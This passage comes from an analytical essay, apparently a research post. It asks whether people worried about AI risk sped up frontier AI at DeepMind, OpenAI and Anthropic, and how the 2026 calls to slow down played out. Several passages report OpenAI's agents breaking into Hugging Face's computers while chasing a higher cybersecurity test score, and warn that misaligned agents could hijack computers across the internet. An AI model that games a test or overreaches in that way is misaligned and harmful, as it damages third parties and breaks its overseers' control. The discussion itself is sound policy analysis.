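Remmelt Ellen, whose 2025 article accused Amodei's circle of accelerating AI, treated these events as one story of decline. He conceded that none of the releases he listed was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI, but he still considered Anthropic reckless.

The Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 answered that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that the essay was "one-sided and uncharitable". He objected to Ellen's assumption that commercial success could not be part of a good safety strategy, and to Ellen's low opinion of the company's safety research. If he had shared Ellen's view, he wrote, he would have quit and spoken out years ago. Before joining, he had written a list of things that would make him leave, and he later added to it. The list included a severe or wilful violation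 of the scaling policy, and misleading the public about it.

He gave few details, partly for lack of time, and some of his confidence came from information he could not share. Ellen himself had called the essay unbalanced, which gives the employee's second complaint some support. But readers can check the essay's main events without relying on Ellen's interpretation, because Anthropic itself published Claude 3's announcement and each version of its policy.

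Another commenter later asked whether the third version of the scaling policy had crossed one of the employee's lines. He argued that if Anthropic could rewrite a commitment whenever it became too burdensome, it was hard to imagine what would violate it. This objection applies to any policy that a company can amend by itself, and an employee's promise to resign only partly answers it.

### At the frontier in late 2026

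Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, gave it a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equaled roughly four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

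Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by October 31, 2026, according to a company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had struggled against OpenAI that summer.

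In June, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic* what the company would need to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. The offer price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, the figure Scripps News reported in November. According to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), the shares closed their first day at just over $97, which implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October. The safety-minded investors had supplied most of the money in the first two rounds, but those rounds made up only about half of one per cent of the total. Anthropic's obligations had grown even faster. In 2023 it had said that training AI still cost far less than big scientific projects such as the Hubble telescope. It now had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expected to incur about half of that by the end of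 2030.

Anthropic still says that its technology could be disastrous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought that the company mentioned this danger only briefly, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

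He also noted two positions in the filing that bear on the old promise. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company but would not slow down alone, although in 2026 it had called for the industry to slow down together. Its central business plan was to use AI to improve AI, which it expected to need to do to keep up with its rivals. Taken far enough, that process is the intelligence explosion the safety community had feared from the start.

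## Would frontier AI have come as fast without them?

In each case so far, people worried about AI risk gave a laboratory something it needed. How much they sped up AI depends on how soon somebody else would have provided it. The table compares the cases on that point. The judgements in its fourth column are rough, and the one for OpenAI is the best supported because the lawsuit made its founders' emails public.

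| Case | Who was worried | What they supplied | Could others have supplied it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding, 2010 | Legg, Yudkowsky | Ideas about AGI; an introduction to Thiel | Probably, but perhaps two years later | About $2 million from Thiel; a program that learned Atari games by 2013 |
| DeepMind's later investors, 2011–14 | Tallinn, Musk | Money; a seat on the board | Mostly | Sale to Google, with safety terms that did not last |
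| *Superintelligence* and San Juan, 2014–15 | Bostrom, Tallinn, FLI | Ideas, contacts, a respectable public case | Not easily for Altman; Musk was already worried | Altman's call for regulation; $10 million for safety research |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Musk, Altman, Sutskever | The decision to start; money; the promise of a safer rival to Google | Unlikely | A bidding war for researchers, then the GPT models |
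| Open Philanthropy's grant, 2017 | Karnofsky, Moskovitz | $30 million; approval | Mostly | A board seat for Karnofsky |
| Language models at OpenAI, 2017–20 | Amodei, Christiano and colleagues | Labour; the case for scaling | Yes, but later | GPT-3, then ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's first money, 2021–22 | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried | Most of $704 million; approval | Mostly for the first round, less clearly for the second | A model that Anthropic kept private in 2022 |
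| Anthropic at the frontier, 2023–26 | Amodei and his co-founders | Models; the idea of a race to the top | Partly, since OpenAI and Google had similar models | Claude roughly level with OpenAI's best model in November 2026 |

Money was usually the easiest thing to replace. Thiel's investment in 2010 and Bankman-Fried's in 2022 were probably exceptions, because nobody else seems to have been ready to offer as much on similar terms. Decisions that only a few people could make were much harder to replace, such as Musk and Altman's decision to build a rival to Google and Amodei's insistence on using all of Microsoft's 10,000 chips for one model. Donors' money therefore probably had less effect than these decisions did.

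### Each laboratory against the last

In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said, in Salon's lightly edited version, that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

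Altman was partly teasing a fierce critic of his company, and it suited him to give that critic a share of the blame. His claim about DeepMind agrees with Yudkowsky's own account of introducing its founders to Thiel. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check. In 2015 Altman publicly praised Bostrom's book, rather than Yudkowsky's work, and told Musk that he wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. But Altman is the best witness to what persuaded him, and Bostrom's book owed a good deal to Yudkowsky. The remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the founders, but it doesn't show how much later AGI would come without that influence.

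Émile Torres, the philosopher and historian who wrote the Salon article, made a broader accusation. Torres traces Yudkowsky's influence to a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001, whose advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". Legg wrote for the list years before DeepMind existed. Torres thinks that people who fear AI keep building it because they believe that somebody will build AGI eventually, and that they are the best people to do it safely. Without them, Torres argues, "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all".

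Critics who care more about the industry's power than about extinction have reached a similar view. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people who speak most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

Torres documents many connections between people worried about AI risk and the labs, but says much less about what would have happened without those people. Torres also concludes that governments should stop listening to them. That doesn't follow, because someone who helped cause a danger may still describe it correctly.

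The order in which the companies were founded is better evidence for Torres. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they feared Google, and Amodei's group started Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI. In early 2023 Musk signed an FLI open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Four months later he announced xAI, which he has since merged into SpaceX, although he had often warned against leaving AI to a big corporation.

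Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would spare it the commercial pressure that had changed OpenAI. It still raised $1 billion within about three months and used it to hire researchers and buy computing power.

A new company does not always mean more work on AI, since its researchers may have moved from another lab, as when OpenAI staff left for Anthropic. But it also buys its own computers, bids for staff and gives the other companies one more rival to worry about. According to Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. If he is right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left because they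 thought it too careless, even while Anthropic was keeping its own model private.

The programmer Simon Willison recalls a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT, which suggests that the chatbot boom could easily have started some months later. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby thinks that companies lost their incentive to go slowly once the public had taken to ChatGPT.

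In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander recalled the hope of the early 2010s that DeepMind would be left to work slowly and carefully without a race, and he blamed Musk's founding of OpenAI for ending that hope. Over the previous year, forecasts of superintelligence on the site Metaculus had moved from around 2043 to 2031, which seemed to leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Forecasts can also change because people discover how far AI has already come, so the twelve-year shift doesn't measure how much OpenAI sped up AI.

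The case that one lab led to the next is weakest for DeepMind and OpenAI. Altman's first email to Musk named Google as the company to beat, and Google would have had a strong AI laboratory even if DeepMind had never existed. Without DeepMind, Musk would not have feared Hassabis in particular, but he might still have feared Larry Page. The case is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI and left because of what happened there.

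### What came from elsewhere

The safety community played no part in developing much of the technology behind modern AI. Google started the AI laboratory Google Brain in 2011. One of its founders, the Stanford professor Andrew Ng, later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the image-recognition program AlexNet at the University of Toronto and trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games.

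Christiano points out in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the transformer came from Google researchers who were trying to improve machine translation. He adds that Alec Radford's idea of first training such a network on large amounts of text also had no relationship to alignment. He is right about Radford's motives, but Radford worked at OpenAI, which people worried about AI risk had founded and funded. Money given for safety could still have brought his idea to the world sooner.

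Investment in AI was growing too. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Oliver Habryka guessed that the world would put between $200 billion and $500 billion into AI in 2023. He had put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano could accept the figure, and thought an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka answered that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and might count for three to five times as much. That would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

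These estimates date from early 2023, and investment has since grown much larger. In December 2025 Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, interviewing Google co-founder Sergey Brin, spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars even at single companies. Nobody knows how much of that money would have come without ChatGPT. Christiano's figure could still be about right if most of it would have, but it is much too low if ChatGPT persuaded companies to spend what they would otherwise have held back for years. So the claim that investment was growing anyway is less certain than the claim that the scientific ideas came from elsewhere.

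### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is the best guide to what would have happened without them, because it had the researchers, chips and money to do everything OpenAI did. It also had a chatbot, which became famous when a Google engineer said it was sentient, but Google did not release it.

In the 2025 interview, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little in the transformer after publishing it in 2017. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google was "too scared" to bring chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". He said that OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a very smart insight. Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Amodei's circle, says that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade the company's executives to spend much more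 on language models. Ellen also cites Karen Hao's view that Chinese companies would not have started such work on their own.

ChatGPT ended Google's hesitation. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* cites a New York Times report that Google's managers declared a "code red" and moved several teams onto AI. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had merged its two main AI laboratories. This suggests that OpenAI very quickly changed what its strongest competitor did.

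Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a different account at a technology conference in October 2025, saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reports that he said Google waited because the chatbot still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from the company. He said ChatGPT's launch excited him because he knew that "the window had shifted".

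Brin's account deserves more weight because he was admitting a mistake, while Pichai has an obvious reason to say that Google was nearly ready. But they were talking about slightly different things, since Google may have been a few months from launching a chatbot and still years from spending as heavily on language models as OpenAI did. Pichai's own phrase about the window suggests that ChatGPT changed what the public would tolerate, which Google could not easily have done alone. People relied on Google for facts, so a chatbot's mistakes would have damaged it more than they damaged a start-up.

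Other companies were also close. Anthropic had Claude, and a commenter on Christiano's essay noted that people were impressed with Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots played fictional characters. OpenAI expected competition too. In an email to his board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Altman wrote that a move they were discussing would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and, in a passage Willison quotes, make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". ChatGPT instead brought money and new companies into the field.

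The evidence suggests that without OpenAI, the public would have had a good chatbot within about a year of November 2022 if somebody else had already scaled up language models as OpenAI did with GPT-3. But Google's caution in 2020 and 2021 makes it doubtful that Google would have done that soon.

Google did recover. It had led AI research for years when ChatGPT caught it off guard, Fortune (2025) reports, but three years later its Gemini 3 model had impressed analysts and OpenAI had declared a "code red" of its own. A rich company that starts late can evidently do a lot to catch up, which suggests that an early start matters less than it appears.

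### What a two-year head start is worth

A simple calculation shows how a lead can shrink. Suppose that a laboratory trains its first large language model in 2020, and that without it nobody would have tried until 2022. Suppose also that the computing a serious project can afford grows fourfold every year, through better chips and bigger budgets together. By 2022 it has grown by

4 × 4 = 16

so the latecomer's first model can use sixteen times as much computing as the pioneer's first model did. It skips the small models and starts at the size the pioneer reached after two years.

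The latecomer still lacks what the pioneer learned in those two years about algorithms, data and engineering. Suppose that each year of such learning makes a given computer three times as useful. After two years the pioneer gets 3 × 3 = 9 times as much from the same machine. Computing and learning together move the pioneer forward by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, and at that pace a gap of 9 takes

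ln 9 / ln 12 ≈ 0.88 years

to cover. So of the two years by which the pioneer started early, the frontier has gained a little under eleven months. The other thirteen disappear, because the chips and the money would have been there anyway.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If university researchers and Google would have learned the same lessons by 2022 without the pioneer, the gap is zero and the early start gained nothing. The gap is larger if budgets grew only because the pioneer's results impressed investors. Suppose that improvements in chips alone would have let the latecomer afford twice as much computing after two years, instead of sixteen times as much. The latecomer then has an eighth of the pioneer's computing and none of its experience, so it is behind by a factor of 8 × 9 = 72. At the same pace, that is about 1.7 years, so nearly the whole lead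 remains.

The result therefore depends mostly on what "afford" means. Google could afford to train something like GPT-3 in 2020, but it did not think the model was worth the money. People who believe that companies would soon have spent heavily without an example to follow will think the labs sped up AI by months, while those who believe companies needed the example will think the effect was much larger.

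The calculation also assumes that computing power grows for reasons outside AI research. If progress mostly feeds on itself, because better models attract the money and do the research that produce the next ones, a year's gain brings every later milestone forward by a full year. In a 2023 debate with people who made this objection, Christiano thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by about six months, because chips, skilled workers and investment take time to arrive whatever the models can do. The case that progress feeds on itself has become stronger since then, now that Anthropic plans to use AI to improve AI.

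Alexander wrote in 2023 that competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within a few months and that nobody had won "a commanding lead". The public delay was longer. DeepMind did not describe its comparable model, Gopher, until December 2021, nineteen months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Even that gap does not show how long the world would have waited without GPT-3, because DeepMind gave more resources to language models after seeing it, and rivals had an advantage that a pioneer lacks, since they already knew the approach would work.

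### The dispute over hardware overhang

The same reasoning leads some people to conclude that an early start makes AI safer. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry about hardware overhang with a thought experiment in which a government bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifts the ban. Chips keep improving during the ban, so once it ends laboratories can immediately train far larger models, and AI improves in a sudden jump instead of gradually.

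Altman used this argument in February 2023 in an essay on OpenAI's plans. He thought the safest future combined an early AGI with a slow takeoff, partly because an early AGI would come with "less of a compute overhang". Bostrom had started from the same fear in 2014 and concluded that faster progress in chips was probably bad, whereas Altman concluded that OpenAI should use the chips as they became available.

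Critics soon pointed out that Altman was trying to get many more chips built. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* argues that this contradicts his reason for hurrying, which was that a shortage of computing would keep the takeoff slow. Altman could answer that OpenAI would use the new chips as soon as they were ready, so none would lie idle, but building chip factories would still remove the shortage. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman* took the contradiction as a sign that he had made up the reason afterwards.

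Another participant there could not see why building AGI early would mean a smaller overhang. Companies in 2023 were spending far less on computing than they could have, so an AGI built then would have had plenty of room to expand. The phrase "ten years until AGI" causes part of the confusion. It may mean that researchers work steadily for ten years, using up the available computing as they go, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once, which is the dangerous case. Altman's argument applies to a halt, and nobody had proposed one that OpenAI was likely to follow.

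Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more basic objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book. They doubt that using all the chips keeps change gradual, because intelligence seems to have thresholds. The step from chimpanzees to humans was gradual, but much too fast for other animals to adapt. The computers that train an AI can also run many copies of it once training ends, so the overhang would appear anyway. And since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, a clever AI would probably find ways to do far more with the same machines. They add that building AIs sooner does not teach anyone how to make them care about people. Altman disputes this last point, since he thinks his company's best safety work has come from its most capable models.

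Heninger looked for a similar jump in other technologies and found no clear example. This counts somewhat against the argument, but chips are unusual because companies would keep improving them for games and scientific work even if nobody were allowed to train a large AI model.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated how much more computing the same money would buy after a three-year pause. He supposed that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards in that time, each four times as good at running models as the last, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing. But Nvidia has been releasing a new generation about every two years, which would make the factor about 8. He also assumed that every generation would improve as much as the last had, and that a pause would not reduce Nvidia's reasons to invest.

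Ellen pressed this last point on a defender of the laboratories, who argued that it was better to scale language models early because somebody who did it later would have better chips and move faster. Ellen replied that chipmakers had invested more because of the race that followed ChatGPT. The defender agreed that AI chips were further ahead than they would otherwise have been, but didn't think this changed his conclusion. Ellen admitted that he didn't know how to model this effect properly. It is a serious difficulty for the overhang argument and the calculation above, because if the pioneers are the reason chips improved so fast, anyone who started later would have had less computing power to use.

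*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people use the idea to make different claims. Some think a pause would do harm overall because of the jump afterwards, while others claim only that it would help less than one might expect. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, defended the stronger claim in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), arguing that a pause would end sooner or later and leave everyone with less time to learn from powerful systems. She would oppose even a successful worldwide pause, because she thinks the government needed to enforce it might turn into a permanent tyranny. A sceptic asked in reply why nobody had yet trained a billion-dollar language model if the cost of computing was what held companies back.

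The calculation supports only the weaker claim. Losing thirteen months of a two-year lead still leaves eleven months of acceleration. To show that starting early was good, one must also show that time close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth much more than time now. Christiano thinks it is. If speeding up AI by a year now slows it by half a year later, and a later year is twice as useful for safety, the loss and gain cancel out. But he guessed that faster progress had stopped being worthwhile at about the time of GPT-3. Similarly, Alexander reported that a safety researcher said the arguments for hurrying had made sense five years earlier, when there was little to experiment on, but no longer did.

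Alexander also doubted a plan much like Amodei's at OpenAI, in which careful developers build up a lead and use it to work on safety once AI becomes dangerous. They might lose the lead, or use it to sell products instead. No laboratory had kept a long lead when Alexander wrote, and none has one in late 2026.

### The four claims, laboratory by laboratory

The charge against the community has four parts, and the answers differ from one company to another.

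| Claim | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people helped to found, fund or staff it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would not have arisen, or not so soon, without them | Probably true of its early start | Very likely | Certain for its founders, doubtful for its first investors |
| It moved the frontier beyond what others were about to do | Yes in game-playing, little in language | Yes, clearly | Little before 2024, somewhat since |
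| Concern about safety was the motive | In part, behind the wish to build AGI | In part, mixed with fear of a rival | Largely, mixed with distrust and ambition |

The evidence about DeepMind is strong on the first claim and uncertain on the rest. The introduction to Thiel may have saved the company as much as two years, but Hassabis would have tried to build AGI anyway. DeepMind's programs for Atari games and Go were well ahead of others', but they did not lead directly to today's language models. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's method as brute force, and DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019. So DeepMind probably affected the speed of AI mainly indirectly, through the researchers it attracted to the field and through Musk's fear of the company.

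The charge fits OpenAI best. Without Altman's and Musk's worries about who would build AGI, it is hard to see who would have started a well-funded laboratory to compete with Google in 2015. Greed explains that decision poorly, since OpenAI began as a non-profit. OpenAI also had the largest effect on the frontier. If it scaled language models eighteen months before anybody else would have, the assumptions used above leave eight to fifteen months of real acceleration, depending on whether others would have raised their spending without its example. The eighteen months are a guess that seems reasonable given Google's reluctance, but someone who thinks Nvidia or Microsoft would have built a GPT-3 within a year could fairly choose a smaller number.

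This is far more than the weeks that Christiano and Habryka argued over, because they were estimating only the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of OpenAI's whole existence. It is less than Ellen's guess of a few years, which was about a chatbot rather than AGI.

Distrust of Google led OpenAI's founders to act on their worry about AI by starting the company. Altman's early call for regulation is evidence against critics' claim that the worry was a pretence, though little of the plan he then sent to Musk was about safety.

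Anthropic's founders were worried about AI, so the company would not exist without such people, but several of them would probably have gone on building models at OpenAI. Its safety-minded investors mattered more to its independence than to its existence. Until Claude 3, Anthropic's models were well behind the best ones. Since 2024 it has been a strong competitor to OpenAI and Google, and its very large orders for computing help pay for new chips and data centres that a defender of the laboratories would say were coming anyway.

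## What having safety-minded people at the frontier has achieved

Even if OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by many months, the people who founded or joined the labs because they feared AI can argue that there is a benefit in return: when AI becomes dangerous, the people in charge will take the danger seriously and slow down. They had a chance to show this in 2026, when AI was doing a growing share of the work of improving AI and a group of OpenAI's own agents had attacked other companies' computers.

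### What the founders say they offer

Dario Amodei made the argument at length on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the risk from AI depends on how people build it and that, since many organisations can build powerful AI, a careful company can make everyone's systems safer through the race to the top. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He did not name a practice or a company.

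He also conceded the critics' main point, writing that a leading company has more influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) used both admissions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which argued that Anthropic's race for the lead makes others race too, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this.

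To prove the founders' case for having safety-minded people at the frontier, worried leaders would have to give up something valuable that other leaders would have kept. Warnings aren't enough, because a chief executive gives up little by making them.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, that could slow or pause AI development. OpenAI made a similar proposal about a week later. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

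OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The title refers to a situation in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everybody stopped.

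On 28 July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, as did Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement had passed 1,200 signatures by the next day.

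The statement is good evidence that worry about AI had spread far beyond the founders. It is weaker evidence that the worry changes what companies do, because signers gave up nothing by signing it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, recognized the gap between worry and action and wrote that he wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

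On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly", and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it could not withstand the pressure on them. Researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

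Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought people at the labs were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

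Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His assessment is in tension with Amodei's November promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise sets no deadline for having a plan, so the company can go without one for years and still keep its word.

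On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, the heads of four companies backed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published an essay at ten in the morning, New York time. Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed early in the afternoon. Demis Hassabis wrote in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct. All four had been warning about AI for more than a decade.

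In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers. He proposed that:

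- each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Amodei also thought there was a limit to how far democratic countries should slow down, because he did not want them to lose their lead over China.

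Amodei wrote that he had opposed a pause in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the dangers of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so he thought an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. Paul Christiano had similarly argued that time close to dangerous AI is worth more than time earlier. Amodei's version is also convenient for Anthropic, because it means that slowing down was pointless while the company grew from a small laboratory into a leader.

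### What changed afterwards

President Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House on 29 September, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Amodei called the accord "a start".

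OpenAI's record is mixed. On 18 August it announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that day, said that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within four weeks. At a staff meeting, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In an interview released on 12 September, he put off taking OpenAI public, saying there was too much safety work to do first. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

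The worst evidence against OpenAI came out on the day of the accord. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other companies. If the report is right, worried staff at OpenAI saw the problem coming but could not get their leaders to act.

Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice for safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

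Six weeks is a real cost, but a small one. Epoch AI's index of AI ability has been rising by about 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress is worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, beat the previous record by five. The delay is also no more than a sixth of the eight to fifteen months by which OpenAI's early scaling may have brought AI forward. A month now may be worth more to safety researchers than a month in 2020, as Amodei and Christiano think. But if one company waits and a rival of about the same strength does not, the frontier moves almost as fast as before.

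The 14-day wait is an even smaller burden. If Anthropic trained a model that advanced the frontier every three months, its researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time and could use the previous one meanwhile. Anthropic also decides for itself which models meet that description, a weakness much like the one in DeepMind's agreement with Google.

Amodei's best defence is that a company can't do much more alone. He wrote that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and he now wants a law that requires audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic has since slowed down a little, but not enough to show that its leaders would give up first place.

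### Are the warnings a sales tactic?

Some critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate.

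Alexander also points to people without a commercial interest in AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

This is convincing about sincerity, and Altman's blog posts from February 2015, before he proposed OpenAI, also support it. But a sincere warning can also benefit the person who gives it. Berkowitz suggests that backing a slower pace may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI and an election was 51 days away. Sacks said that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

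The details of Amodei's proposal count against that charge. He wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted protection would probably ask instead for one mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with both of Amodei's positions. Still, a large company could afford audits more easily than a small one, so the rules might help Anthropic even if nobody designed them to.

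Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, was less trusting in June. He told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*) that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay is some evidence against his view, though the release of Claude Fable 5.2 somewhat supports it.

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, thinks the leaders' sincerity matters less than it seems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and adds that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell its shares. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace even if its concern is genuine. This objection is compatible with everything Alexander says about the leaders' beliefs.

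A harsher reading is that the founders have lost control of a race they helped to start. In September Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneer, told the UN Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are "locked in a race" to make them more powerful (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The events of 2026 support this reading better than the claim that warnings about risk are a sales tactic. The leaders publicly agreed that they should slow down, and within two months the record for AI ability had risen again. The founders can answer that others would have raced without them, and that those people might not have wanted to stop at all.

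### Advice to worried researchers

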